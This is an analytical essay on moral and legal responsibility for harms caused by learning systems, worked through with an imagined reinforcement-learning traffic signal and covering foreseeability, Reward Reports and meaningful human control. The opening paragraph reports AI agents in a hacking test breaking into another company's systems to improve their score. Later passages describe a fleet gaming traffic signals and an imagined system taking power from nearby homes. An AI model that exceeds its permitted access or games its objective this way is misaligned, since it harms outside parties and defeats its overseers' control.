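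Hilbert's most recent example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, during a test of hacking ability, broke into another company's systems to improve their score. He argues that when a system pursues a goal in an unexpected way, the people who set the goal are more responsible for having set it. But here the operator had switched off safety controls on a system it was testing for hacking ability. That is a good reason to blame the operator for the risk, whether or not the general claim about goals is right. The case for blame is much less obvious when a signal reduces waiting in an unforeseen way.

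Sparrow and Hilbert both compare machines to children but reach opposite conclusions about responsibility. Sparrow compares them to children who have left home, and Hilbert to a 15-year-old whose parents lend him the car. The traffic signal is closer to Hilbert's teenager, since the city can inspect, restrict or switch off the signal at any time.

Hilbert makes a strong case that there will be people to question after an accident, and often someone who should pay, but he doesn't show that one of them will always deserve blame. He discloses that he has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, so he isn't a disinterested observer, though his argument still has to be judged on its merits.

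### Whether the machine could be responsible

Sparrow also considers blaming the machine itself. He imagines docking a robot's wages, locking it up, giving it electric shocks and destroying it. He argues that none of these would count as punishment unless the robot could suffer in a way that would make people feel they had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A robot like that would be a moral person. An army would then have to care about its destruction as much as about a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of using robots.

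The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues for punishing robots anyway. Companies are a simpler challenge to Sparrow's argument, since they can't suffer either, yet people blame and fine them. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, by the philosopher John Danaher, describes Christian List's proposal to treat some AI systems like group agents, with a certain form of moral and legal responsibility. But a company has money to pay a fine and members who can understand a criticism and change how the company works, while a signal controller has neither. Engineers can retrain the controller after a crash, but that repairs it rather than holding it responsible.

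*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) agrees that systems built to optimise an objective can't bear responsibility, and concludes that the gap is a "mirage" because all the responsibility then rests with designers, deployers and operators. This doesn't follow. Responsibility isn't a fixed amount that must go to someone else if the machine can't take it. When lightning burns down a barn, usually nobody is responsible. To show that the designers are responsible, one has to show that they could have known about the danger and done something about it.

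Legal personhood is a more modest idea, because a legal person needs to be able to hold rights and duties, as a company can, but doesn't need to suffer or understand blame. A 2017 European Parliament resolution proposed considering a form of "electronic personhood" for robots. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that something like this is most needed when an AI agent can do serious harm and nobody can identify its owner. It suggests ways to hold either the AI or an associated entity accountable.

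The city knows who owns its signal, so making the signal a legal person would add little. Someone, probably the manufacturer or the city, would have to give the signal money or insurance before it could compensate anyone. That party would then be paying indirectly, and might pay less if the signal's funds ran out. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry more broadly about what they call legal solutionism. A system that compensates victims efficiently may distract people from asking who was at fault and how to prevent the next accident.

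### Whether society could do without the machines

Matthias lists traffic control among the tasks that simple, verifiable programs can't handle, and thinks most people would not accept leaving such tasks undone. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* makes the same point about medicine. If a system makes fewer mistakes than doctors do, refusing to use it harms patients, and people probably can no longer avoid such systems altogether.

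Traffic signals are a poor example of a system that needs learned control, because actuated control works without any learning. Learned signals reduced delays in simulation, which is useful but not indispensable. A city that found the risks unacceptable could keep its old signals and accept longer queues.

This also weakens Matthias's defence of the elevator's manufacturer, that there may have been no safe system to sell. For traffic signals, there is an older system with a known record, so a city that chooses the learned one to save drivers a few seconds can reasonably be asked to justify that choice.

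### Whether somebody ought to answer

Whether anything has gone wrong morally is a separate question from whether anyone is to blame. Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), thinks the whole debate rests on a mistake, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also denies that autonomous AI causes a responsibility gap. Danaher summarises Tigard's argument as a dilemma. If people can trace responsibility to a human, there is no gap. If they can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame, the demand for someone to blame is misplaced, so there is still no gap.

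The second half of the argument is too quick. Suppose a manufacturer divides its work so finely that no employee can see the risk of crashes. An injured driver could fairly complain that somebody should have been in a position to see it. Tigard could answer that whoever organised the work that way is responsible, and in many cases that would be true. But it takes an investigation to find out, so it makes sense to demand an answer before anyone knows whether there is a culprit. Tigard's own *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* gives a reason to take such demands seriously, since it describes holding people responsible as a way of demanding moral regard and improving future behaviour.

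Danaher's *retribution gap* arises because people often want to see somebody punished after a harm, and with an autonomous machine there may be nobody who deserves it. Compensation doesn't satisfy this wish. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note, citing Danaher, the wish can also lead people to look for a scapegoat. In the imagined city, that could easily be the head of the traffic department, who has to face the council and whose name everyone knows. If she took every reasonable precaution, punishing her would be unjust.

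One proposal is for someone senior to accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. A mayor could promise to answer for the new signals, to resign if they turned out to be dangerous, and to see that the city paid the injured. Because she volunteered, this would avoid much of the unfairness that troubles Sparrow, and she would have a strong incentive to ask hard questions before the signals were switched on. Her promise would create duties to explain and to pay, but it can't make her guilty of something she didn't do. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes a related idea from Goetze, *vicarious responsibility*, in which people answer for a harm they are morally entangled with, somewhat as parents apologise for a window their child has broken.

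Other philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but think some are harmless. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a version of this view by Simpson and Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society tolerates this, and Simpson and Müller would tolerate the same from learning machines if the machines reduce the total risk and the risk to each person is as low as technically feasible.

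Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable but object that this argument assumes agreement on what counts as reasonable care. Engineers have settled standards of care for bridges, but people still disagree about what those standards should be for a learning system. If engineers alone decide what is feasible, they may sincerely conclude that nobody was at fault when the public would disagree. The imagined signal would fail Simpson and Müller's test anyway, because crashes went up and the designers could have added simple limits on its timing.

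In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher goes further and argues that some gaps are welcome. Some decisions are tragic, in that every option wrongs or harms somebody, and handing them to a machine could spare people the heavy burden of making them. This has some appeal for a doctor who must choose between two patients. It works less well for a traffic signal that trades delay against crashes, because the designers' reward function already gives crashes a weight, even if that weight is zero. The designers have therefore made the tragic choice in advance, and the machine applies it at every junction.

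## What designers can foresee about a policy they did not write

Matthias's argument depends on the claim that the makers of a learning machine can't know enough about what it will do. How convincing this claim is depends on what they would have to know, because makers who can't predict a particular crash may still be able to predict that crashes will become more common.

### The act, the strategy, the kind of harm and its rate

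The designers of the imagined signal might have foreseen any of four things, some of them much earlier than others.

| What they might foresee | Example | When they could first have known |
|---|---|---|
| The exact act | On a wet Tuesday evening the signal ends a green after nine seconds, and a van hits the car in front | When it happened |
| The strategy | The policy saves waiting time with short, irregular greens | After training, from its timings in the simulator |
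| The kind of harm | A controller rewarded only for short waits may trade safety away | Before training, from the reward |
| The rate | 2.6 crashes a year at each junction instead of 2.0 | Roughly, after tests with realistic drivers, and accurately only after use on many streets |

Nobody can foresee the exact act of a learned policy, or the next crash at a fixed-time traffic signal. If being unable to predict the specific event excused designers, it would excuse the makers of every machine.

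When the designers wrote the reward, they probably could not have predicted that the signal would learn to give short, irregular greens. But by the time the manufacturer sold the signal, its policy had already controlled many hours of simulated traffic. Although the simulator could not produce collisions, it could record how long each green lasted, and a simple chart would have shown the pattern. The designers therefore had a much weaker excuse for not foreseeing the strategy by the time of the sale. The exception is a signal that keeps learning, since its strategy can change after the sale.

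Designers can often work out from the reward alone what kind of harm a policy might cause. Chapman, Scoville and colleagues (2022), in *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy*, discuss a controller that sets fishing quotas and is rewarded for the size of the catch. If its discount factor is 0.9 per year, a tonne caught next year counts as only 0.9 tonnes caught now. In this simple model, unless the stock grows by more than about 11 per cent a year, the highest-scoring policy is to catch everything now. The designers could work out the danger of overfishing by hand, without knowing what quota the trained policy would set in any given year.

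For the traffic signal, designers would also need to know about the dilemma zone, which any traffic engineer could have explained. They could then foresee that harm was possible, but not whether it was likely. Some ordinary adaptive signals have good crash records, while the *SafeLight* simulation produced extra collisions. A designer who knew of both could not have said whether crashes would rise or fall, and so had good reason to find out before selling the signal.

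### Whether the kind or the rate is enough for blame

Suppose a contractor leaves a trench open across an unlit pavement overnight, and a pedestrian falls in. The contractor didn't know who would fall or when, but hardly anyone would accept that as an excuse. He is to blame for leaving the trench open, and he knew enough to make that decision properly. By the same argument, designers who could foresee that their reward might lead a policy to sacrifice safety can be to blame for a crash even if they didn't foresee that particular crash or the strategy that led to it.

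However, foreseeing the kind of harm isn't enough on its own to make going ahead wrong. Anyone who sells ladders knows that some buyers will fall, and selling ladders isn't wrong. Whether a ladder is acceptable depends on how often people fall, how badly they get hurt, and what it would cost to make the ladder safer. Foreseeing the kind of harm gives designers a duty to investigate, and the rate of harm, together with the available precautions, largely determines whether they should go ahead. Designers who foresaw the danger but never tried to estimate its size are to blame for that failure, even if the signal later turns out to be safe.

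Matthias denies that a statistical fact about machines can settle who is responsible for what one machine did. He is right about the individual crash. If ten junctions together had 20 crashes a year under the old signal and 26 under the new one, about six are extra, but we can't tell from the totals which six. The chance that a given driver's crash was one of them is about 23 per cent. The signal logs might give better evidence, such as a green that ended unusually early just before a rear-end collision, but some cases will stay uncertain.

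The decision to sell or install the signal is different because it covers every junction at once. If a manufacturer knew that its signal would probably cause six extra crashes a year in a city and sold it anyway to save drivers a few seconds, it can't reasonably claim that it lacked knowledge just because it couldn't identify those crashes in advance.

A better reply for Matthias is that a machine that keeps learning has no fixed rate. But its makers can foresee the kind of harm it might cause and limit that harm with rules that no update can change, such as a minimum green time for a traffic light.

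### Porter on harms that nobody foresaw

*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) examines cases in which careful people fail to foresee a harm, which are the hardest cases for anyone who disagrees with Matthias. In one example, a care home uses robots that help residents stand up and adapt to each person's preferences. One resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is making noise outside. The combination causes the robot to pull too hard and too fast, wrenching his shoulders and wrists.

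Porter accepts that people sometimes lack the knowledge and control that responsibility normally requires, but denies that this leaves a gap in responsibility. She treats the use of an autonomous system as delegation. The harm is *attributable* to the people who took part in the decision to delegate, which means that it is fair to assess their conduct morally. They include those who delegate on the spot, such as the care home manager, and those who designed, constrained and approved the system. They are also *blameworthy* if they were negligent, or if they left moral values out of their assessment of the risk and the purpose of using the machine didn't justify the risk it imposed on others.

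This works well for the imagined city. The crashes would be attributable to the designers, the manufacturer and the city officials, and the argument over blame would be about whether slightly shorter queues justified the danger. This also explains why good intentions and careful testing might not be enough, because people can measure a risk accurately and still have no right to impose it.

Porter's account partly supports Matthias, though. If everyone was careful and the purpose justified the risk, the harm is attributable to people who don't deserve blame for it. The account also depends on designers being able to estimate the rate of harm, because nobody can judge whether a purpose justifies a risk without some idea of how large the risk is.

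Nobody could have predicted the effect of the lawnmower on the lifting robot, but pulling too hard is an obvious risk for a machine that lifts frail people. An investigator should ask why the robot was able to use that much force.

### What lawyers expected courts to do

Courts usually hold someone liable for carelessness only if the harm was reasonably foreseeable. Karnow (1996), in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*, argued that this requirement would defeat many claims over intelligent software. His example is Alef, an imaginary air traffic control system of many interacting programs. Aircraft manufacturers wrote some of them, pilots and controllers wrote others, and Alef's own programs generated the rest. Alef might detect that collision warnings sound long before a collision is close, and start routing aircraft nearer to obstacles than it should.

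Karnow concedes that everyone expects complex software to cause some damage. But he says the law holds people liable only for *types* of harm they could foresee, and he thinks nobody could foresee the type that Alef's errors of judgement would cause. He therefore argues that courts should treat such an error as a superseding cause, an event so unexpected that it frees the people who acted earlier from liability, as an extraordinary storm can.

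Many of his examples don't support this. Aircraft collisions are exactly the type of harm that air traffic control exists to prevent, even though nobody could predict Alef's reasoning about the warnings. His case is stronger when he imagines Alef taking electricity from nearby homes to protect its own supply, which its designers might never have thought of. A traffic signal that can only hold a green or switch to another phase can do far fewer things that its designers wouldn't foresee.

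Although Karnow was very pessimistic about foreseeing the type of harm, he thought its frequency would be predictable enough to insure. Under his proposed "Turing Registry", developers would submit a program for certification and pay a premium that rose with its intelligence and therefore its risk. The registry would compensate victims whenever a certified program was involved, regardless of fault.

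Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, is concerned with *emergence*, behaviour that a system produces without anyone having programmed it. Stanford CIS's *Self-Driving Cars, Thinking Machines Will Test Limits Of Tort Law* reports the example of a hybrid car that learns it runs most efficiently if it starts the day with a full battery. One night its owners forget to plug it in, so it runs the petrol engine instead. In the Communications of the ACM version, the car is in the garage and everyone in the household dies. The designers tell the court that they had no idea this would happen.

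Calo worries that a court would have victims but "no perpetrator", because nobody intended the behaviour. He says in Stanford CIS's *The Law and the Robot* that the law tends to assume people intend what they do or can at least foresee the consequences. But the designers' excuse that they could not foresee an accident depends on how they looked for risks. They can foresee more if they start from the actions they permit instead of trying to guess what the policy will learn. If they asked what a car might learn to do to save fuel, they could easily have missed the danger of it running its engine in a garage. If they had asked what could go wrong when a car is free to start its own engine, they would probably have thought within minutes of exhaust fumes in a closed space.

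Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, considers foreseeability together with autonomy and causation. He thought the legal system would have to confront such problems for injured people to get compensation. He proposed regulating AI indirectly through differential tort liability, which would expose some systems to stricter liability than others, instead of relying entirely on the courts' existing rules.

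Legal scholars disagree about how serious the problem is. Rachum-Twaig (2020) calls the actions of AI-based robots almost inherently unforeseeable and concludes that negligence and product liability can't deal with them adequately. Chapman and colleagues similarly argue that because a reinforcement learning policy depends partly on what the software encounters in use, a developer could blame outside influences for a bad result, and a court might accept that the result was unforeseeable.

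In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) argues that when autonomous AI agents injure people, American courts should use clear categories that favour the injured to decide whether a developer owed a duty of care, instead of asking in each case how predictable the events were. Courts would still look closely at the facts when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the harm was too remote. In effect, foreseeing the kind of harm would be enough to create the duty.

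Few of these predictions have had a clear test in court. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane, 2026) discusses a wrongful-death case over Tesla's Autopilot driving system. Tesla argued that the driver should have been paying attention and intervened, but the jury was not persuaded. That outcome makes it harder for manufacturers to count on shifting the blame to users. It is much weaker evidence about Karnow's superseding cause, because the defence Rane describes concerned the driver's conduct, and because Autopilot is one company's product, whereas Alef has many authors.

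### How designers can find out more

How much designers can foresee depends partly on how thoroughly they test the policy. Simulation is the cheapest way to test it, provided that some of the simulated drivers brake late or misjudge a yellow light.

Ordinary simulation shows what happens on typical days. In *adversarial testing*, people or programs search for the situations in which the policy does worst. For a traffic signal, they might combine heavy rain, a failed detector and an unusual surge of traffic from the side street, then vary the combination to produce as many near misses as possible. This search can quickly reveal kinds of harm, but it doesn't show how often they occur in real traffic.

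In a staged release, the city starts with a few junctions and expands only if they do well. Crashes are too rare to show this quickly, but hard braking is common enough. Suppose a junction has 40 hard-braking events a day under the old signal, or 280 a week. A 30 per cent increase would bring the weekly count to 364. If the events are independent, a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 500 such comparisons. Hard-braking counts from one junction could therefore provide a warning in about a fortnight.

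An incident database lets operators pool what they learn. Five cities with ten junctions each might all regard a few extra crashes as bad luck, even though their combined records would show a pattern. A database also changes what manufacturers can be expected to foresee. Karnow notes that courts ask what a reasonable person should have expected, which changes with custom and general knowledge. Once one city has published a report of crashes caused by irregular greens, the next manufacturer can hardly claim that such crashes were unforeseeable.

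After an accident, test records help show what the manufacturer knew or should have known. If it saw near misses increase in its tests, it knew about the danger. If it skipped a cheap test that its competitors ran, it should have known. If it ran the best tests available and found nothing, its claim that it did not foresee the accident is much more believable. Rane wants courts to ask whether manufacturers did proper checks or were "willfully blind". She also wants independent testers to use a representative sample of real uses, since a manufacturer could otherwise choose tests that its product is sure to pass.

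### Reward Reports and the fleet that games the lights

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document, called a Reward Report, that would record what designers considered and why. It states what the system optimises, which measures its overseers will watch, how it might fail, whom it affects and how those people can seek redress. It also lists the rewards and features the designers rejected. Designers begin the report before deployment and keep revising it, with a log of changes and a list of events that trigger an update.

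For the imagined traffic signal, the designers might write in one entry that the reward counts only waiting cars, and that they considered a penalty for hard braking but dropped it because their simulator didn't model braking realistically. In another, they might require a review if rear-end crashes rose by a fifth. A council could understand both entries without knowing anything about neural networks.

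Gilbert and colleagues give the example of a fleet of automated vehicles that learns to game the traffic signals of a residential neighbourhood, disrupting traffic in ways that other road users must accommodate. They don't say how, but the cars might space themselves so that the detectors keep extending their green light. The designers could be at fault for failing to document the behaviour, the city planners for allowing the fleet despite documented risks, or the fleet managers for hiding the documents as the behaviour became foreseeable. A series of dated reports would help an investigator decide between them by showing who knew what and when.

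One proposal is that designers should fully catalogue a policy's possible behaviours before deployment. That is too much to ask if it means listing every strategy the policy might learn. Listing the kinds of harm it might cause is more realistic, especially when the system has only a few permitted actions.

### Why some harms stay hard to foresee

Designers can't tell much about what a neural network will do from the numbers inside it. Rane points out that after a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, even its makers are unlikely to know exactly what went wrong. This makes it hard to explain a single act, but it is less of an obstacle to measuring how often such acts happen. Similarly, doctors knew a lot about the effects of aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked.

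The rates of rare events are harder to estimate. Suppose a city wants 95 per cent confidence that a signal causes fewer than one fatal crash per 100 junctions a year. It would need about 300 junction-years without a fatal crash, such as 100 junctions for three years, and by then the signal would be in regular use. Simulation can supply the extra hours of operation, but its estimates are only as good as its model of how drivers behave in emergencies, for which real data is scarcest.

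Change can also be abrupt, as it was when the true reward collapsed in larger networks. Something similar could happen as learned signals spread across a city. Few drivers will change their route if one junction gets a learned signal, but if 200 junctions get one, traffic may shift in ways that no single-junction trial could have revealed. Designers can test the exact network they intend to sell and expand in small steps, but even a small step can cross an unknown threshold.

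### The risk of writing the risks down

Gilbert and colleagues expect Reward Reports to make harm more foreseeable, and so make it easier to show that a design choice was negligent. They say greater transparency could shift the burden of liability onto the producer. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to write as little as possible. Rane describes a closely related paradox, in which the people best placed to foresee harmful AI behaviour currently have the least incentive to look for it.

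Suppose a manufacturer that does little testing can expect ten crashes, and victims can prove their case in 30 per cent of them, so it expects to pay for three. If it tests thoroughly, fixes what it finds and documents the rest, crashes fall to five, but the documents help victims prove 70 per cent of their cases. It then expects to pay for 3.5 crashes plus the cost of the tests, which leaves it financially worse off even though it has halved the number of crashes.

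In principle, ignorance shouldn't protect the careless manufacturer, because courts consider what it should have expected as well as what it knew, but the victim then has to prove what the missing tests would have shown. Rane proposes that the law presume AI behaviour is unpredictable, and let makers rebut this by publishing thorough analyses, independent tests and data that others can check. If that raised the careless manufacturer's chance of losing to 90 per cent, it would expect to pay for nine crashes instead of three, and testing would be much cheaper.

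Documentation can also protect the manufacturer by shifting some of the responsibility to the buyer. A city that installs a traffic signal after reading that its reward does not count crashes can't later claim it didn't know. The manufacturer therefore has a reason to disclose the danger, but city officials have a reason not to ask about it. A council could address this by refusing to buy any signal without this documentation and publishing it before the vote.

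## Human control over a learned policy

Matthias requires control over a policy as well as knowledge of what it may do, and he says that the makers and operators of learning machines lack that control. In the imagined city, the obvious test case is the traffic engineer, who runs the control room and has a switch that returns any junction to its old timing.

### What the traffic engineer controls, and when

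Someone has *direct control* of a signal if they choose each of its actions. The engineer never has this. Ten learned signals, each making a decision every five seconds, make two decisions a second, which is too many for her to choose herself. She didn't have direct control under a fixed-time plan either, since nobody chose the individual greens once the plan was running. Hardly anyone would ever have been responsible for a traffic light if responsibility required direct control.

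*Supervision* means watching the system and being able to intervene. The engineer can do this from the day the signals go live, at least while she is at her desk.

People can also control a system's design, deployment and withdrawal. The designers mostly control the design, because they choose the reward and the simulator. The engineer can demand tests and a minimum green time before the city signs the contract, pick the junctions at installation, and recommend removing the signals whenever new crash figures arrive. She probably influences the crash rate more by drafting the contract than by watching her screen for the following year.

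*Designing Lethal Decisions*, a Modern War Institute commentary on military AI, makes a similar argument about weapons. It places control mainly at the design stage because operators under time pressure can't give consistent answers about how much risk to civilians is tolerable. The same applies to trading crashes against delay, which nobody should have to do during rush hour.

Control over earlier choices also matters for blame, as when someone approves a machine's release. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call this indirect control and argue that philosophers have been too quick to find responsibility gaps because they overlook it. Indirect control answers Matthias's premise about control but not his premise about knowledge. The engineer had indirect control because she could have refused the signals, but she is to blame only if she had reason to refuse them.

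Veluwenkamp and Hindriks prefer to talk about *control gaps*, in which a machine has causal control over something without the moral control it should have or imitate. The traffic signal controls the lights, but it can't respond when its timing is hurting people. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think people have a duty to close such gaps enough to make the risk acceptable. An advantage of this approach is that the duty applies before anyone crashes.

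### Tracking and tracing

The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners agreed that humans must keep such control but had no detailed theory of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, starting from the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, a person has the kind of control over an action that matters for responsibility if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with a phobia of going outdoors may lack this control, because they can see that a person outside needs help but can't act on that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and give two necessary conditions for controlling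 it.

The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts. The test for this comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and concerns what would happen if the facts were different. For example, a weapon's sensors should register children at the target if and only if children are there, and the weapon's behaviour should change accordingly.

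A policy rewarded only for short queues would time the signal's lights in much the same way whether its short greens caused no extra crashes, a few, or hundreds. The only difference would be its reaction to the queue behind each wreck. By itself, it therefore fails the tracking condition. The policy that always favours the main road fails because it learned to follow the wrong feature of the traffic, even though its reward was sound. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background.

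However, the "system" includes people and institutions as well as the machine. A fixed-time signal doesn't respond to crashes either, but an office that reviews crash records and changes the timing does. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that the human elements can provide this response. A learned signal could therefore satisfy the tracking condition if somebody watched the crash rate and acted on it soon enough. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are more doubtful about systems that reprogram themselves, which may not demonstrably track anyone's reasons. That doubt applies to a policy that changes every hour, unless fixed limits keep its changes harmless.

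Changing the surroundings can help too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated vehicles that can't deal safely with cyclists. A city could likewise keep traffic signals run by learned policies off fast roads, where the dilemma zone is longest.

The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how an army could fail this test without anyone intending misuse. The programmers know the weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

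The imagined city could easily fail in the same way. The designers know that the reward ignores crashes, but they consider road safety the city's job. The city's engineer, who knows that this job is hers, assumes that any signal on the market must have passed a test of its effect on crashes. A one-page explanation in plain English from the manufacturer, along with some training, might be enough to fix this.

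Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also explain who should have asked for that page. An airline pilot normally defers to the collision-avoidance system in an emergency, when there is no time to check whether it works. So the pilot has a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to. Designers have a duty to make such checks possible. The engineer should therefore find out before installation whether she'll be able to see the timings and switch the policy off. A manufacturer who hides the timings shares responsibility for what she misses.

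A system can meet both conditions and still be bad. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both, and so would a council that knew about the extra crashes and accepted them to shorten queues. The council would have control, and its critics would know whom to blame.

### Objections to the account

Veluwenkamp (2022) points out that the word "reasons" is ambiguous. A *motivating* reason is what moves someone to act, while a *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If the council cares only about complaints from commuters, a signal that ignores crashes still responds to the council's motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must mean responding to normative reasons, because the theory of responsibility behind it refers to normative reasons. A drug addict acts on a strong motivating reason, but lacks control because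 she can't act on the good reasons to stop.

This causes a problem if tracking is also supposed to identify who is responsible. On many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, the fact that a crash would injure someone is equally a reason for the engineer, the designers and the mayor. A signal that responds to that fact isn't responding to the reasons of any one of them in particular. Veluwenkamp considers three solutions and prefers to let tracing alone determine who is responsible, with tracking as a requirement on how the system behaves. That seems right, and the account loses little, because a safety engineer can ask whether the signal responds to danger without first deciding whose reason the danger is.

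Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises a harder problem, which is that a system can't follow the balance of reasons when the reasons neither make one option better nor make the two equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz's example is a choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Delay and crashes may be like this. Reasonable people could be unable to rank 32 seconds of delay with 2.6 crashes a year against 40 seconds with 2.0. Cutting another half second from the first option wouldn't settle the matter, as it would if the two were exactly equal.

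Kozlovski finds that existing proposals for putting the tracking condition into practice, including Veluwenkamp's, don't deal with such cases, and he leaves the solution to future work. One possible reply uses Ruth Chang's idea, which he discusses, that people can commit themselves to one of two such options and thereby give themselves a reason for it. If so, it matters who makes the commitment. An elected council can make it openly by voting for a crash weight, whereas a programmer who leaves crashes out of the reward may make it without noticing.

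Kozlovski also observes that the account deliberately leaves open what it takes to "understand" a system. Probably nobody understands the signal if that takes expert knowledge of the network's inner logic, but a salesman does if a general idea of what the signal usually does is enough. A sensible standard for the engineer would be knowing what the reward omits, which traffic the designers trained the signal on, and how long its green lights last in practice. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2023), in *Meaningful human control*, accept that engineers lack clear requirements and propose properties that developers can act on.

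### Why a supervisor may not restore control

A common response to these worries is to assign a person to watch the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that this is enough, and the example of a traffic signal illustrates why.

The engineer is too slow to intervene, because a three-second yellow ends before she could notice that it came at a bad moment, let alone reach a switch.

She also has less information than the controller. It receives every detector reading, while she sees a map with coloured dots and a few camera feeds. Veluwenkamp notes that a supervisor who can't assess a system's recommendation may lack the knowledge to judge when to intervene. In an example Kozlovski adapts from Baum and colleagues, a personnel manager rejects an applicant on the advice of an accredited program that has a hidden bias. The manager has the final say, but he can't explain the rejection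 and doesn't know that he is discriminating.

People's attention also fades. In an experiment published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed roughly one in six during the first half hour and roughly one in four after that. A nine-second green is harder to notice than a double step, because it looks like an ordinary green, while a double step is unmistakable to anyone who is looking.

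The worst difficulty is noticing a slow rise in crashes. Six extra crashes a year across ten junctions is one every two months, and nothing distinguishes it from the crashes that would have happened anyway. Alarms wouldn't help much. If software flagged the strangest 0.1 per cent of decisions, she would get about 173 alarms a day. Even if every extra crash followed an alarm, only about one alarm in 10,500 would precede an extra crash.

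More recent research gives little reason to expect that adding a person will reliably improve results. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two working together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. Most of these people were using AI advice to complete a task, which differs somewhat from supervising a machine. Still, the result suggests giving the engineer the judgements she is better at. She probably can't time a green light better than the policy, but she can tell whether a pattern of injuries is acceptable.

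Supervisors may also lose the skills they need to take over. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after doctors there began using AI to spot growths that can become cancerous. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. Other changes over that period may have contributed to the fall. But an engineer who hasn't timed a junction by hand for three years will probably be worse at it when the policy fails.

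### The moral crumple zone

Despite all this, people often blame the supervisor first. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. The pilots made serious mistakes, but they suddenly had to fly by hand, with confusing instruments, in conditions where automation normally flew the plane. The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash is another example.

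A badly written contract could put the city's engineer in the same position. If it states that she "monitors the signals at all times and intervenes when necessary", the manufacturer can cite that sentence after every crash. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci intend the tracing condition to prevent this by requiring that people have the skills and motivation their role demands before others hold them culpable. They also want to avoid the opposite mistake of excusing everyone for a preventable accident.

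An investigator could ask whether another competent engineer, with the same screen and working hours, would have prevented the crash. If not, the fault lies with whoever designed the job. But if the engineer had received a report linking the new signals to rear-end collisions and ignored it, she deserves blame, and calling her a moral crumple zone would wrongly excuse her.

### Controls built around the policy

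Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list safety engineering as a way to close control gaps, alongside meaningful human control, social control, and machines that are moral agents. For a signal, safety engineering mostly means putting ordinary devices and procedures around the network so nobody has to keep up with it second by second.

| Control | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits on actions | Any forbidden timing, whether it comes from a bad reward, a wrong goal or random exploration | Harm from permitted timings, such as irregular greens |
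| Simple fallback controller | Failed detectors and unfamiliar traffic, if something triggers the switch | A misspecified reward, because the policy seems to be working well |
| Frozen version | Changes caused by continued learning | Faults already in the policy, and changes in the street |
| Approval of each update | New faults that show up in tests | Faults the tests don't cover, and old faults that remain |
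| Logs | Nothing at the time, but they help investigators tell the causes apart | Anything nobody records or reads |
| Outcome monitoring with a withdrawal threshold | Any departure that raises the crash rate enough, including one nobody foresaw | Small rises, and all the harm done before the threshold |

Signal hardware already enforces some hard limits, which also make continued learning easier to defend. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* argues that the unpredictability of self-learning weapons need not rule out their use under some restricted conditions, and a signal is much easier to restrict than a weapon.

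The junction's old actuated program could serve as the fallback controller, but deciding when to switch to it is harder. Sensible triggers include a detector that reads zero all through rush hour, or a queue longer than any in training. Neither would have fired in the imagined city, because queues there were short and every detector worked.

Approval takes work, which limits how often a policy can change. A traffic signal whose policy updated every hour would go through 8,760 versions a year. Testing each for four hours would take about 35,000 hours, the full-time work of 20 engineers for one junction. In practice, the engineers would approve updates without reading them. A city that wants meaningful approval should accept perhaps four updates a year and test each one on stored traffic data from both a January night and a July afternoon, to check for catastrophic forgetting.

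### How many months of crash data a city needs

Outcome monitoring is the only control in the table that could catch a cause nobody had thought of. It is also slow.

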